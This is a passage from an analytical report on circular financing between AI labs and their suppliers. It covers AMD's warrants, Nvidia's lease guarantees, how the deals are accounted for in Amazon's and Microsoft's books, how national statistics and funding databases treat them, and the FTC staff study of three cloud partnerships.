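SoftBank's $30 billion came with no announced purchase, so OpenAI could spend it with any supplier. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had just raised its forecast of cumulative cash outflows through 2030 by $111 billion, to $665 billion, and did not expect positive cash flow before 2030. The whole $122 billion would cover less than a fifth of the forecast outflows.

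### AMD's shares for OpenAI's orders

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, reversed the usual direction of investment in its deal with OpenAI. As OpenAI buys AMD's chips, it receives warrants, which are rights to buy AMD shares at a fixed price. UBS noted that OpenAI could end up with a significant stake in AMD, and DW reported that OpenAI had agreed to become one of AMD's biggest shareholders.

If the fixed price is close to zero, a warrant works like a rebate paid in stock. Suppose a lab buys $10 billion of chips and earns warrants on 10 million shares at one cent each. If the supplier's shares trade at $100, the warrants are worth about $1 billion, and the lab has in effect received a 10% discount. The discount rises to 20% if the share price doubles and falls to 5% if it halves.

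The supplier spends no cash to issue the shares, but its existing shareholders each end up owning a smaller part of the company. The lab must first pay for the chips, and it gets cash only when it sells the shares or borrows against them.

Warrants like these may be worth billions, but they don't appear in a lab's funding total because nobody has bought any of the lab's shares. Nvidia's purchase of OpenAI shares, by contrast, adds the full sum to OpenAI's funding total, even if OpenAI then spends all of it on Nvidia's systems. The AMD deal also gives OpenAI an interest in AMD's share price, which OpenAI's own orders can raise.

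### The telecom comparison

Critics of these deals often cite the telecom boom of the late 1990s. Kahn describes how equipment makers such as Cisco, Lucent and Nortel lent money to young telecom companies, which used it to buy the makers' equipment. Just before the 2001 crash, Cisco and Nortel had each extended financing worth more than 10% of their annual revenue. The five largest makers' combined financing exceeded 123% of their earnings.

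The telecom companies had installed much more capacity than their customers wanted. When many of them went bankrupt, equipment makers lost future sales and were left with unpaid loans. Networking equipment businesses lost more than 90% of their value over the following decade. Some companies had also made reciprocal deals. Global Crossing, a fibre-optic network operator, for example, bought services from other companies while they bought the same value of equipment from it, often at the end of a quarter, so that it could meet its sales forecasts.

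UBS replied that such deals were significant but "not overwhelming". One gigawatt for OpenAI would bring Nvidia $35 billion, or 13% of the $272 billion of revenue that analysts then expected for 2026. UBS also argued that Nvidia would invest further only as evidence grew that AI could earn money, whereas telecom suppliers had made fixed commitments. It added that the four biggest technology companies could pay for most of their data centres from their own operations, and expected them to have $203 billion left over in 2025 after capital spending.

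UBS was too cautious by its own measure. In November, Nvidia reported revenue of $177.8 billion for the first half of its fiscal year and $115.8 billion for the third quarter. It expects $130 billion in the fourth quarter, which would bring revenue for the year to January 2027 to about $424 billion. A $35 billion sale would be 8% of that.

But the 13% figure is not enough to dismiss the telecom comparison, because it measures one customer's purchases in one year, while the telecom figures measure how much suppliers had lent. A supplier's total exposure to its customers can grow even if its financed sales are small each year, and Nvidia's exposure grew very quickly in 2026.

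### Nvidia's guarantees

In July 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) described reports of a $250 billion guarantee for an OpenAI campus in Ohio, plus $350 billion of financing for chips. DW retold this as talks "to provide $250 billion to OpenAI". A guarantee is a promise to pay someone else if OpenAI fails to, so it provides OpenAI with no money.

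The agreement that Nvidia signed in August was much smaller. A developer, SB Energy, will build and own the campus, and OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease. Nvidia's guarantees cover the first 4.25 gigawatts and are capped at $105 billion. In exchange, the site will host only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. Nvidia also invested $1.5 billion in SB Energy, according to *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026).

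According to *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026), if OpenAI defaults, SB Energy must first try to find another tenant at the same price, then try to sell the building. Nvidia pays only the remaining shortfall, and OpenAI must repay Nvidia. For example, if OpenAI abandons a building that Nvidia has guaranteed at $10 billion, no tenant will pay the old rent, and the building sells for $7 billion, Nvidia pays $3 billion and has a claim on OpenAI for that amount. The claim would be worth little if OpenAI had stopped paying because it was insolvent.

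Dina distinguishes between the buildings and the rent more sharply than Nvidia does. Nine days later, Nvidia told investors that the guarantees were limited to "defined portions of lease and power payments". However those portions are defined, Nvidia would cover part of any payments OpenAI missed.

OpenAI benefits from cheaper financing. Kahn reported that startups building data centres had paid interest of up to 15%, against 6% to 9% for a large, established company. On $10 billion of debt, a fall from 15% to 9% would save $600 million a year. None of this belongs in OpenAI's funding total, but it lets OpenAI rent a campus that lenders might not have financed on OpenAI's credit alone.

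Nvidia has made similar promises to other customers. It has guaranteed $3.5 billion of leases for smaller cloud companies. It has also agreed to rent up to $36 billion of capacity from companies that buy its chips, an obligation that shrinks as those companies find other customers. In September 2025, Kahn counted one deal of this kind, worth $6.3 billion. Nvidia has signed another $20 billion of data centre leases that it expects to pass on to others.

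| Customer financing as a share of | Telecom equipment makers before the crash | Nvidia, guarantees only ($108.5 billion) | Nvidia, with capacity and lease promises ($164.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | Over 10% (Cisco and Nortel) | 26% | 39% |
| Annual earnings | Over 123% (five largest makers) | 46% | 70% |

The Nvidia percentages are based on its expected revenue for the year and twice its first-half operating income. Its promises are well above the telecom level as a share of sales but well below it as a share of profit, because Nvidia keeps about two thirds of its revenue as operating income. Paying the full $105 billion would take a little over five months of operating income at the first-half rate. This is the best evidence for UBS's view that the suppliers are much stronger than their predecessors, but an OpenAI default would probably come when Nvidia's sales were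 falling too.

The table also leaves out share purchases. Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the first half of its fiscal year, equal to 24% of its revenue, up from $1.2 billion, or 1%, a year earlier. Some of that money went to companies that are not its customers. A supplier can lose everything it puts into shares, as it can with a loan, but a customer in trouble doesn't have to repay its shareholders, so shares are less likely than loans to push it into bankruptcy.

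UBS's point about conditions has held up less well. The letter of intent tied Nvidia's money to chip deployment, which shows that OpenAI has ordered chips but not that anyone is paying to use them. Nvidia then replaced the plan with an investment that had no announced performance conditions, and later provided guarantees on 20-year leases. Both are closer to the fixed commitments of the telecom era, although the guarantees shrink over time and end early if OpenAI earns a good enough credit rating.

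The main difference from 2001 is demand. Telecom companies laid cable that stood unused, whereas GPU capacity sold out in early 2026 and rents rose. That is strong evidence against a glut today, but rents also reflect what labs can pay with their suppliers' money. Kathryn Harrigan of Columbia Business School argues in *With Jensen Huang back as CEO* (Estrada, 2026) that this support makes it harder to tell how much demand there would be without it. The first guaranteed phase in Ohio should open in the year to January 2029, and OpenAI expects to spend more than it earns until 2030. Nvidia's guarantees would therefore begin while OpenAI still depends on investors to pay its bills.

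Nvidia's management has become more cautious. According to Estrada, Kress reportedly questioned in the spring how Nvidia chose the borrowers it backed and how it valued the guarantees. In November Kress told investors that Nvidia would be "disciplined and selective in our support". Nvidia is also trying to bring in other lenders. In August it announced plans with Apollo, BlackRock and four other financial firms to raise over $500 billion for AI infrastructure, "subject to definitive agreements". Like the $100 billion of September 2025, that sum should not be counted in any total until someone signs a contract to pay it.

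## The same deals in suppliers' accounts and investment statistics

A letter of intent adds nothing to an investor's accounts, but once the investor pays for shares in a lab, the deal can raise the investor's assets, then its sales, then its profit. By the end of September 2026, Amazon had paid $18 billion for its position in Anthropic and recorded it in its accounts at $238.7 billion. Statisticians and the databases that track private funding record the same deals under their own rules, so one payment can appear in several published totals.

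### One deal in the investor's books

Suppose a cloud provider pays $10 billion in cash for a tenth of a lab, valuing the lab at $100 billion. Over the next two years, the lab spends $8 billion of that money on the provider's cloud. The provider spends $6 billion building data centres to do the work and $1 billion on power and staff. Outside investors then value the lab at $150 billion.

| Event ($ billion) | Provider's cash | Provider's profit |
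|---|---|---|
| Buys a tenth of the lab | −10 | 0 |
| Builds data centres | −6 | −2 |
| Sells computing to the lab | +8 | +8 |
| Pays for power and staff | −1 | −1 |
| Outsiders raise the lab's valuation | 0 | +5 |
| Total after two years | −9 | +10 |

The provider spreads the cost of the data centres over six years, so two years of depreciation reduce its profit by only $2 billion. It reports a $10 billion profit even though its cash has fallen by $9 billion. The $19 billion difference consists of assets it still owns, which are shares that it values at $15 billion and data centres with $4 billion of cost left to write off. Om.co's *What Microsoft's 10-Q Says About OpenAI* follows Microsoft's money through similar steps, from investment to Azure revenue to gain, and finds nothing improper in them.

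Amazon's accounts show the same gap between profit and cash. In the first quarter of 2026 it recorded $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*). In the second quarter it had $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mainly from Anthropic (Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla, 2026). Over the twelve months to September, Amazon spent $42.4 billion more on property and equipment than its operations brought in (Amazon, 2026). That shortfall doesn't include the cash Amazon paid for shares in labs.

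These gains make net income a poor guide to how the supplier's business is doing. Amazon's operating income rose 61% in the third quarter, to $28.1 billion, but its net income fell slightly, mainly because the same quarter of 2025 had included a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic.

### When a payment to a customer reduces revenue

A shop that pays a customer $20 to buy a $100 coat has in effect sold the coat for $80. Under ASC 606, the US accounting standard on revenue, a company that pays its customer must likewise subtract the payment from its revenue, unless the customer provides something distinct in return. If the company pays more than that thing is worth, it subtracts the excess. If it can't reasonably estimate the value, it subtracts the whole payment.

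Accountants treat a lab's shares as separate from its compute purchases, because an investor can hold or sell the shares whether or not the lab ever rents a machine. In the invented deal, the provider pays $10 billion for shares worth $10 billion, so it has given no discount and reports the full $8 billion as revenue. If the shares were worth only $8.5 billion, the extra $1.5 billion would count as a discount, and the provider would report $6.5 billion.

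What the lab does with the money doesn't affect this test. A provider that paid a fair price for the shares subtracts nothing, even if it knew the lab would spend every dollar on its cloud or insisted on it. The result therefore depends on the shares' fair value, an estimate of what they would sell for today. Before a lab goes public, the best evidence is what outsiders paid for the same shares in the same round. That evidence is weaker when suppliers bought most of the shares, as Amazon and Nvidia did in OpenAI's 2026 round.

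Fair value also sets the revenue when a lab pays for cloud credits with shares. The provider values the shares when the parties sign, then records that amount as revenue as it supplies the computing. Suppose a lab issues shares for credits with a face value of $7 billion, and could have bought the same computing elsewhere for $4.2 billion. If the shares are worth $4.2 billion, the provider reports $4.2 billion in revenue. If it accepted the headline valuation as fair, it would report $7 billion for the same computing.

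AMD grants OpenAI warrants for AMD shares as OpenAI buys its chips. Because AMD gets no separate good or service in return for the warrants, it must subtract their value, measured on the day it granted them, from its sales. Nvidia instead bought shares in OpenAI, and it subtracts nothing if it paid a fair price. Two chipmakers could therefore give the same customer the same amount of help and report different revenue.

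Labs now account for a noticeable part of their suppliers' sales. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft recorded $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of its total and more than it made from Xbox, or from search and advertising. In the year to June, OpenAI's share had been about 7%. At the new pace, OpenAI would spend the $250 billion it has promised Microsoft in a little over six years, though part of the $10 billion is probably revenue share and not Azure purchases. Anthropic matters less to Amazon, with minimum payments that average about $11 billion a year, or 6% of AWS's sales at their third-quarter rate.

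### Backlog

A supplier can report growth before it has delivered anything, because its backlog, the contracted revenue it has not yet earned, rises on the day a customer signs. Microsoft's backlog was $633 billion on 31 March 2026, including $627 billion from commercial customers. Microsoft expected to earn only a quarter of the commercial part within a year. By the end of September, the commercial backlog had reached $677 billion, 73% more than a year earlier, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results.

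OpenAI signed its $250 billion contract with Microsoft in October 2025, during the year covered by Microsoft's reported backlog growth. If Microsoft counted the whole contract and OpenAI had used little of it by March 2026, the contract made up about 40% of Microsoft's commercial backlog. Much of the growth would then have come from one customer that Microsoft owns about a quarter of.

A supplier's backlog should include only enforceable commitments. Google can count Anthropic's $121.3 billion minimum, less whatever it has already earned. But once Anthropic can cancel its SpaceXAI contracts on 90 days' notice, only about $9 billion of them will be firm. Even firm commitments depend on the customer's ability to pay. Microsoft says in its report that it considers the "potential renegotiation of commitments" when it estimates its backlog, but it did not publish how much it allowed for this.

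### Four ways to record a change in value

The same rise in a lab's valuation can produce a large profit for one company, nothing for another and a huge loss for the lab itself, depending on what each company holds or owes.

| Company and item | How it sets the value | Where changes appear |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, preferred shares in Anthropic | Latest observed price for similar shares | Profit |
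| Amazon, convertible notes from Anthropic | New estimate every quarter | Mostly shareholders' equity |
| Microsoft, stake in OpenAI | Its share of OpenAI's profits, losses and new capital | Profit |
| Anthropic, the notes it owes Amazon | New estimate every quarter | Loss |

Amazon's position in Anthropic grew from $74.2 billion at the end of March 2026 to $238.7 billion at the end of September. New cash made up $10 billion of the increase, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*. Amazon therefore gained about $154 billion in six months, but its profit can have included at most about a third of that, because its non-operating income was $53.4 billion in the second quarter and it raised the value of its Anthropic preferred shares by $39 million in the third, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

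The missing $100 billion or so is the rise in the notes' value. Under US rules, a company can class a debt security as available for sale. Changes in its value then go into shareholders' equity and reach profit only when the company sells or converts it. Amazon's figures fit this treatment, so Amazon may report further large gains in profit as the remaining notes convert.

Microsoft accounts for its OpenAI stake using the equity method, which applies to stakes large enough to give the investor real influence. It records its share of OpenAI's profits and losses, not the market value of its shares. Microsoft reported $5.9 billion of net gains on OpenAI for the nine months to 31 March 2026, compared with $2.7 billion of net losses a year earlier. It attributed the gains mainly to the dilution of its stake when OpenAI changed its structure in October 2025.

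An investor can report a gain when its stake is diluted. Suppose it owns 40% of a lab with $5 billion of net assets and records its share as $2 billion. Other investors then put in $15 billion, which raises the lab's net assets to $20 billion and cuts the first investor's stake to 30%. Its share is now $6 billion, so it reports a gain of $4 billion without having sold anything.

The $5.9 billion is also the total of three uneven quarters. OpenAI's losses cost Microsoft $3.1 billion after tax in the first quarter, and the effect was close to zero in the third, so the second must have brought a gain of at least $9 billion. In the quarter to September 2026, OpenAI added just $207 million to Microsoft's net income. Microsoft also publishes a profit figure that excludes the effect of its investments in OpenAI but still includes what it earns from OpenAI as a customer.

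Microsoft's balance sheet shows its OpenAI stake at far below market value. In March 2026 its books contained $24.4 billion of equity investments of every kind, less than a fifth of the $135 billion at which it had publicly valued the OpenAI stake alone. Om.co wrote that Microsoft marks the stake up to the latest funding valuation, but that is closer to what Amazon does with its preferred shares, so Amazon's balance sheet shows its investment at near market value.

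Anthropic recorded a loss where Amazon recorded a gain. In the nine months to September it took a charge of $94.3 billion because the notes it owes Amazon had become more valuable. Suppose a lab borrows $1 billion on a note that converts into 100 million shares, and the share price rises from $10 to $50. The lab now owes shares worth $5 billion and records a loss of $4 billion, though it has paid out no cash. Its other shareholders bear that loss, because the lab received $1 billion for shares it could have sold for $5 billion.

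A lab's reported loss can grow because its business is doing well. OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025 and a net loss of $60.4 billion, according to leaked accounts that Cape Fear Advisors analysed. The firm attributes most of the difference to changes in the value of convertible instruments. Operating results are therefore a better measure of how either lab's business is doing.

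### One set of notes at two prices

On 30 September 2026 Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion. Amazon holds all the outstanding Anthropic notes, so both figures cover the same debt. The $15.7 billion difference is about two and a half times the $6.2 billion that Anthropic owes on the notes.

Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Amazon's figure is based on a price of $79.44 per share and Anthropic's on $70.91. Both figures imply about 1.84 billion shares, which is the number the notes convert into, according to reports on Anthropic's prospectus. The companies therefore agree on the number of shares and disagree only on what each was worth.

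Some difference is normal, because a company that owes a debt takes its own credit risk into account when valuing it. Credit risk probably explains little here, since nearly all the value lies in the right to shares. Different assumptions about the coming listing are a more likely cause. Amazon listed "anticipated securities offerings" among its inputs. Anthropic's planned price range at the time of its November filing was $70 to $78, so its own estimate was near the bottom of the range and Amazon's was above the top.

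Each company's estimate made its own accounts look better than the other company's estimate would have. Anthropic's charge would have been $110 billion instead of $94.3 billion at Amazon's price, and Amazon's assets would have been $15.7 billion smaller at Anthropic's. This doesn't show that either company chose its price for that reason, and auditors accept a range of reasonable estimates for assets without a market price.

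The shares sold for $83 seven weeks later, which was closer to Amazon's figure. But fair value depends on what people knew on the valuation date, so the later price doesn't prove Anthropic wrong.

Amazon also used two prices for Anthropic's stock on the same day. It valued its preferred shares at $56.40 each, about 30% below the value it gave the shares it would receive for its notes. The preferred shares keep their last observed price until a new sale, and the last sale was the Series H round in May and June, at $58.90. If Amazon had valued both at the price it used for the notes, its position would have been worth about $276 billion. At the offer price, it would have been worth $289 billion, $50 billion more than Amazon recorded.

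### Ties that only one side names

Tracing money between a lab and its suppliers requires both sets of accounts. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's November prospectus with everything its partners had filed with US regulators in 2026. It counted eighteen ties, treating Google's shareholding and its cloud contract, for example, as two.

| Who names the other in its filings | Ties | Examples |
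|---|---|---|
| Both companies | 4 | Amazon, Broadcom, SpaceX, the data centre company Nscale |
| Only Anthropic | 8 | Nvidia |
| Only the partner | 4 | Akamai, an internet infrastructure company |
| Neither | 2 | CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips |

The count would change a little with a wider window, since Nvidia named Anthropic in a November 2025 report that fell outside the comparison. But some of the omitted deals are large. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai and does not mention the company in its prospectus. CoreWeave announced its Anthropic contract, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in a press release but left it out of its filings.

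A supplier is much more likely to name Anthropic if the contract is large relative to the supplier's own revenue. Akamai, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX all named it, and a year of each company's contract equals at least 39% of its annual revenue. Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not name it, and for both the figure is below 5%. Amazon named Anthropic even though its contract is smaller relative to revenue than either of theirs, perhaps because its investment is so large. With only seven suppliers to compare, the pattern is suggestive at best, but it fits US disclosure rules, which require a company to publish what a reasonable investor would find important.

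The largest contracts, with Google and Amazon, are harder to trace than smaller ones because they are small enough relative to those companies' sales to be reported only as part of a total. Alphabet refers to Anthropic only as "a private company". Even suppliers that have named Anthropic may stop doing so. In their latest quarterly reports, Broadcom referred to "our customer" and SpaceX to "Customer B".

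In May 2026, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its Anthropic agreement as a material contract, according to Cape Fear Advisors. US companies must disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of their revenue, but they need not name the customer. Microsoft reported no such customer for the nine months to March 2026. OpenAI passed that level in the quarter to September.

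### What national accounts include

In the invented deal, the provider invested $10 billion in the lab, the lab spent $8 billion on the provider's cloud, and the provider built $6 billion of data centres. A report on "AI investment" that added these figures would give a total of $24 billion, though only the $6 billion of data centres is new physical investment.

National statisticians would also count less than $24 billion, but more than $6 billion. Buying shares is a financial transaction, which changes who owns what and adds nothing to gross domestic product (GDP). A later rise in the shares' value doesn't count either, so GDP excludes Amazon's gains on Anthropic. Statisticians count the data centres in full as investment, but subtract the value of imported servers elsewhere in the calculation because another country produced them.

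The treatment of cloud spending depends on what the computing is used for. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) explains that computing rented to train a model, as when OpenAI trains one on Amazon's cloud, counts as investment in research and development, provided the lab records it that way. Computing that a lab uses to answer customers is normally an input to its product, so it enters GDP through the price the final user pays, such as the price of a ChatGPT subscription.

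Suppose the lab uses $5 billion of its cloud spending for research and training and $3 billion for serving customers, and imported hardware makes up half the cost of the data centres. Statisticians would record $11 billion of investment, $6 billion for the data centres and $5 billion for the research. After subtracting $3 billion of imports, the investment adds $8 billion to GDP. Part of the $5 billion pays for wear on the machines, whose purchase statisticians already counted, but GDP is a gross measure and doesn't subtract wear.

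Carpinelli and her coauthors estimate that technology investment contributed more than one percentage point to annualised US growth in the first quarter of 2025, but only about 0.3 points after subtracting technology imports. Over the first three quarters, the net contribution was about a fifth of GDP growth. They also cite the economist Jason Furman's calculation that information processing equipment and software made up 92% of the growth in demand in the first half of the year. Both results can be right because Furman's figure measures what Americans bought, including imports, while the net contribution measures what they produced.

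Statisticians are unsure how computing is split between research and serving customers. Carpinelli and colleagues found no data on how much computing goes to final users and how much to businesses as an input, and cloud companies don't separate AI from their other sales. If a lab recorded more of its computing as research, measured investment would rise even though the lab's work hadn't changed.

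### What funding databases include

Databases of private funding cover something narrower, the money companies have raised, but their compilers still have to decide when to count a tranche. CB Insights, a firm that tracks startup funding, has excluded contingent money from its venture reports. If investors have promised a company $20 million subject to milestones and paid $8 million, this rule counts only the $8 million. A compiler who works from announcements would count the full $20 million at once.

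Recording investments when they are announced rather than when they are paid can move tens of billions of dollars between quarters. A database based on announcements would put Amazon's whole $50 billion investment in OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026, while one based on payments would spread it over three quarters. The totals eventually match only because Amazon paid in full. Nvidia's $100 billion would have stayed in the announcement-based database until someone removed it.

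CB Insights has also excluded loans from its venture totals, except for convertible notes, which Amazon used for its first $8 billion investment in Anthropic. It has excluded business partnerships too, even when the partner may later receive shares.

Credits are harder, because a round's size is normally the number of new shares multiplied by their price, and shares a lab issues for credits count at the same price as shares it sells for cash. A compiler could subtract the credits, but few labs publish the split. In the earlier invented deal of $3 billion in cash and $7 billion in credits, the lab received $7.2 billion of value, but a database would show $10 billion if it included the credits and $3 billion if it left them out.

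### Do suppliers inflate the valuations?

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that cloud providers' investments in AI labs push up the labs' valuations. In this account, a provider invests in a lab at a valuation it sets itself, then collects revenue as the lab spends the money on its cloud. Investors in the next round start from that valuation and go higher, so the provider gains without investing again. Unlike an ordinary venture investor, the provider has no motive to press the lab to spend less on computing, and the lab's high costs help to justify the next valuation. Grogan compares the process to a game of hot potato that ends when the lab lists and public investors have to judge its real worth.

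The incentive is real, but the account fits Anthropic's history badly. Amazon's first investments were convertible notes, which leave the share price to be set later. Outside investors led the rounds that followed. Lightspeed, a venture capital firm, led the round that valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025. The investment firm ICONIQ led the next, at $183 billion, and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and the fund manager Coatue led the one at $380 billion in February 2026. None of these investors sells computing to Anthropic, and all of them would lose money by overpaying.

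Grogan also claims that labs pay their investors more than the competitive rate for computing, but the evidence points to discounts. FTC staff found that some discounts for partner labs were larger than advertised ones, and Om.co notes widespread reports that OpenAI gets preferential prices from Microsoft. A provider could still earn back part of its investment at low prices, but those prices aren't evidence that it overcharges a captive customer.

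A weaker version of the argument holds. Amazon put $5 billion into Anthropic's Series H round, and the round's price then set the value of the preferred shares Amazon already owned. In the same quarter, Amazon reported $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mostly from Anthropic. An investor with a large existing stake can afford to overpay for a few new shares because it gains far more on its old ones. But Amazon had little power over the price, because cloud providers supplied $15 billion of the $65 billion round and other investors supplied the rest. However, some of those other investors also owned older shares and so gained from a high price.

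Outside investment is also a less independent check on a lab's valuation than it looks, because investors pay for expected growth, which depends on computing that the lab's suppliers finance. If Google or Broadcom stopped supporting Anthropic's capacity, outsiders would value Anthropic lower. Their prices therefore already include the suppliers' help, though this doesn't make the valuation false.

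Anthropic's listing tested Grogan's prediction, and public investors paid more than private ones had. The shares opened at $111.50, nearly twice the Series H price. Suppliers bought $26 billion of stock alongside the offering, but the public bought $81.3 billion. One day's trading can't show that the price will last, and Amazon's accounts will now be more exposed to changes in it. Amazon owns about 1.94 billion shares, so if it values them at the market price, a $10 fall in the share price would reduce its pre-tax profit by about $19 billion, more than two thirds of its third-quarter operating income.

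The argument that share prices are inflated is stronger for OpenAI, where Amazon and Nvidia supplied two thirds of the 2026 round. SoftBank, the largest investor that doesn't sell computing to OpenAI, already owned OpenAI shares and so also gained from a higher price. OpenAI has not gone public, so its suppliers still value their shares without a public market price to compare.

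## The US Federal Trade Commission's study of three partnerships

Company accounts leave out most of the terms of an in-kind compute deal. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, can demand to see the contracts. In January 2024 it ordered five companies to hand over documents about three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, Amazon's with Anthropic and Google's with Anthropic. A year later its staff published a redacted report that quotes what the companies' executives wrote to each other about the deals. Staff took no position on whether anyone had broken the law.

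### Orders, documents and redactions

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency compel companies to answer questions for a study without accusing them of wrongdoing. FTC staff asked each company for the partnership agreements and the strategic reasons behind them. They also asked how much each partner influenced the other's products, prices and hiring, and how each company's managers expected the deal to affect competition. They requested senior managers' documents since January 2022 on exclusivity, privileged access and the supply of computing to other customers. Each company also had to hand over whatever it had already given other governments on these subjects.

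The agency needed compulsory orders because the public record was thin. Microsoft had never published its total investment in OpenAI, according to Fortune (2024), and Nadella had told an interviewer that it came "in the form of compute and what have you" as well as dollars. Public sources still have large gaps. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, collected over 13,000 documents on who supplies, funds and owns whom in the AI industry, and warned that such documents omit private deals.

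Some commissioners also suspected that the companies had designed the deals to avoid scrutiny. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the government before certain large mergers and acquisitions. Fortune (2024) reported that when the study began, Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter criticised the technology companies for structuring their transactions to avoid US merger law. An earlier FTC study found that five big technology companies made 616 acquisitions between 2010 and 2019 that they did not have to report, 94 of which were above the usual size threshold.

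The five companies supplied information until September 2024, and the FTC (2025) released the staff report on 17 January, three days before the change of administration. Staff had to protect trade secrets, so they removed most names and many figures. Readers can learn that "at least one" provider planned something, but seldom which one. Staff also warned that not every term applied to all three partnerships.

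### What the labs had promised to spend

The report lists the investments in one table and the labs' spending commitments in another. Both tables draw on press reports and company announcements, not on the confidential documents. Dividing a lab's spending commitment by the investment it received gives a rough idea of how much of that investment it had to return as cloud spending.

| Partnership | Reported investment | Reported spending commitment | Commitment as a share of investment |
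|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" | Unknown |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion | At least 50% |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion | At least 118% |

Amazon's 50% is probably too low, because the $4 billion spending commitment leaves out any commitment that came with Amazon's second $4 billion investment, in November 2024. Anthropic had promised to spend an amount equal to 100% of the first investment with Amazon.

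Google's percentage may instead be too low. Its $2.55 billion includes an agreement to invest "up to" $2 billion, which Google may not have paid in full when the labs' commitments became known. If it had paid only half, Anthropic's commitment would have been almost twice what it had received.

For Microsoft, the share is at least about 15%, assuming "billions" means at least $2 billion. It could be far higher, because OpenAI received part of the investment as Azure credits. A lab can spend credits only with the provider that issued them, so it doesn't need to promise to spend them there. A table of spending commitments can therefore make an investment in credits look less restrictive than an investment in cash.

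The ratios also don't account for time. Anthropic had five years to spend its first $4 billion with Amazon. If it spent the money evenly and future payments are discounted at 10% a year, the commitment was worth about $3 billion when Anthropic made it, or three quarters of Amazon's first investment. The ratios also don't show whose money the lab spent, because it could meet its commitment with revenue from customers and keep the investor's cash for salaries.

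### How the provider limits its loss

Circular spending reduces how much a provider can lose by investing in a lab. Suppose a provider invests $4 billion in cash, and the lab spends $4 billion over five years on the provider's cloud services, which cost the provider $2.4 billion to supply. If the lab's shares become worthless, the provider has lost $2.4 billion instead of $4 billion.

The protection is weaker if the lab fails quickly. A lab that spends at an even pace and collapses after two years will have bought only $1.6 billion of computing. The provider will have earned $640 million on it and lost about $3.4 billion overall.

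One provider planned to resell or reuse its partner's capacity if the lab ran out of money, and expected to recover its capital spending even then. Staff redacted the assumptions behind that expectation. But they noted that Microsoft had designed its 2020 supercomputer specifically to train OpenAI's models, and that other developers might find the machine hard to adapt to. Reselling capacity is a better safeguard when the machines are standard.

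The discounts for partner labs hurt other customers. A customer that commits $1 million a year to AWS can reasonably expect about 6% off, according to an industry guide that FTC staff cited. One provider complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce GPUs, and that the discounts were "driving hoarding behavior". In 2023 a provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed GPUs in bursts and could not sign long contracts.

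Staff raised the possibility that a provider would limit computing for its partner's rivals because it now owned part of the partner, but they reported no case of this. A simpler explanation for the shortages they described is that providers served their biggest and most committed customers first.

### Parity and exclusivity

A parity term requires a lab to treat its partner's cloud no worse than another sales channel. One provider listed the kinds of parity it had sought from a lab: new models at the same time, the same features and prices, and equal sales commissions and marketing.

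In at least one partnership, the lab effectively had to keep the models on its partner's cloud equal to those it sold through its own API. It could not release a model on its own API first, or use substantially better models to attract customers there. A lab usually has good reason to want direct customers, because it controls the relationship and doesn't have to share the revenue with a marketplace, but parity removes the easiest way to win them.

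OpenAI's exclusive hosting on Azure, which Microsoft and OpenAI had announced in 2019, was the strictest restriction in the three partnerships. FTC staff also found less visible restrictions in more than one partnership on the lab's ability to share the benefits of the deal with other cloud companies. At least one partnership let the provider's executives advise the lab's management, and at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft also had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person had sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

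Staff added that the providers had used some of these rights more than others. A right to be consulted may have little effect from day to day, but it can matter a great deal when a lab wants to sign with a competing provider.

### The cost of leaving a provider

A lab that wants to change providers faces contractual and technical obstacles. The main contractual one is its commitment to spend a minimum amount with its current provider. Until the lab has met that minimum, it must pay the provider even if it moves its work elsewhere, so a rival could offer the same machines at half price and still not win its business.

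Staff thought a lab might also have to stay with a provider to receive later investments from it. Another cost is the egress fee some providers charge for moving data out of their cloud, which can be large for AI labs because they store a lot of data.

The technical difficulty of switching comes largely from chips and their software. Programs written with CUDA, Nvidia's software for its GPUs, run only on Nvidia chips. Amazon's equivalent, Neuron, works only with Amazon's own AI chips, such as Trainium, so a lab that changes chips must rewrite the code that controls them. FTC staff quoted press reports that moving to Trainium could make it harder for Anthropic to use other clouds or lease data centres, because Amazon did not supply the chips to facilities run by other companies.

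FTC staff cited OpenAI's move to Azure as an example of slow migration. OpenAI agreed to the move in July 2019, and a December 2020 change to its public code was labeled "move to azure". Staff inferred that the migration was still under way after 17 months. This is weak evidence because the change was to the code of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. It shows that OpenAI still had something left to move, but not that this included its main research.

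### What providers could see

At least one provider could see its partner lab's customer count and week-to-week changes in the lab's revenue. At least one contract required the lab to share financial information, which one of the five companies called "very sensitive". One provider described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". It expected working closely with the lab on chips, networks and data centres to help it beat its competitors.

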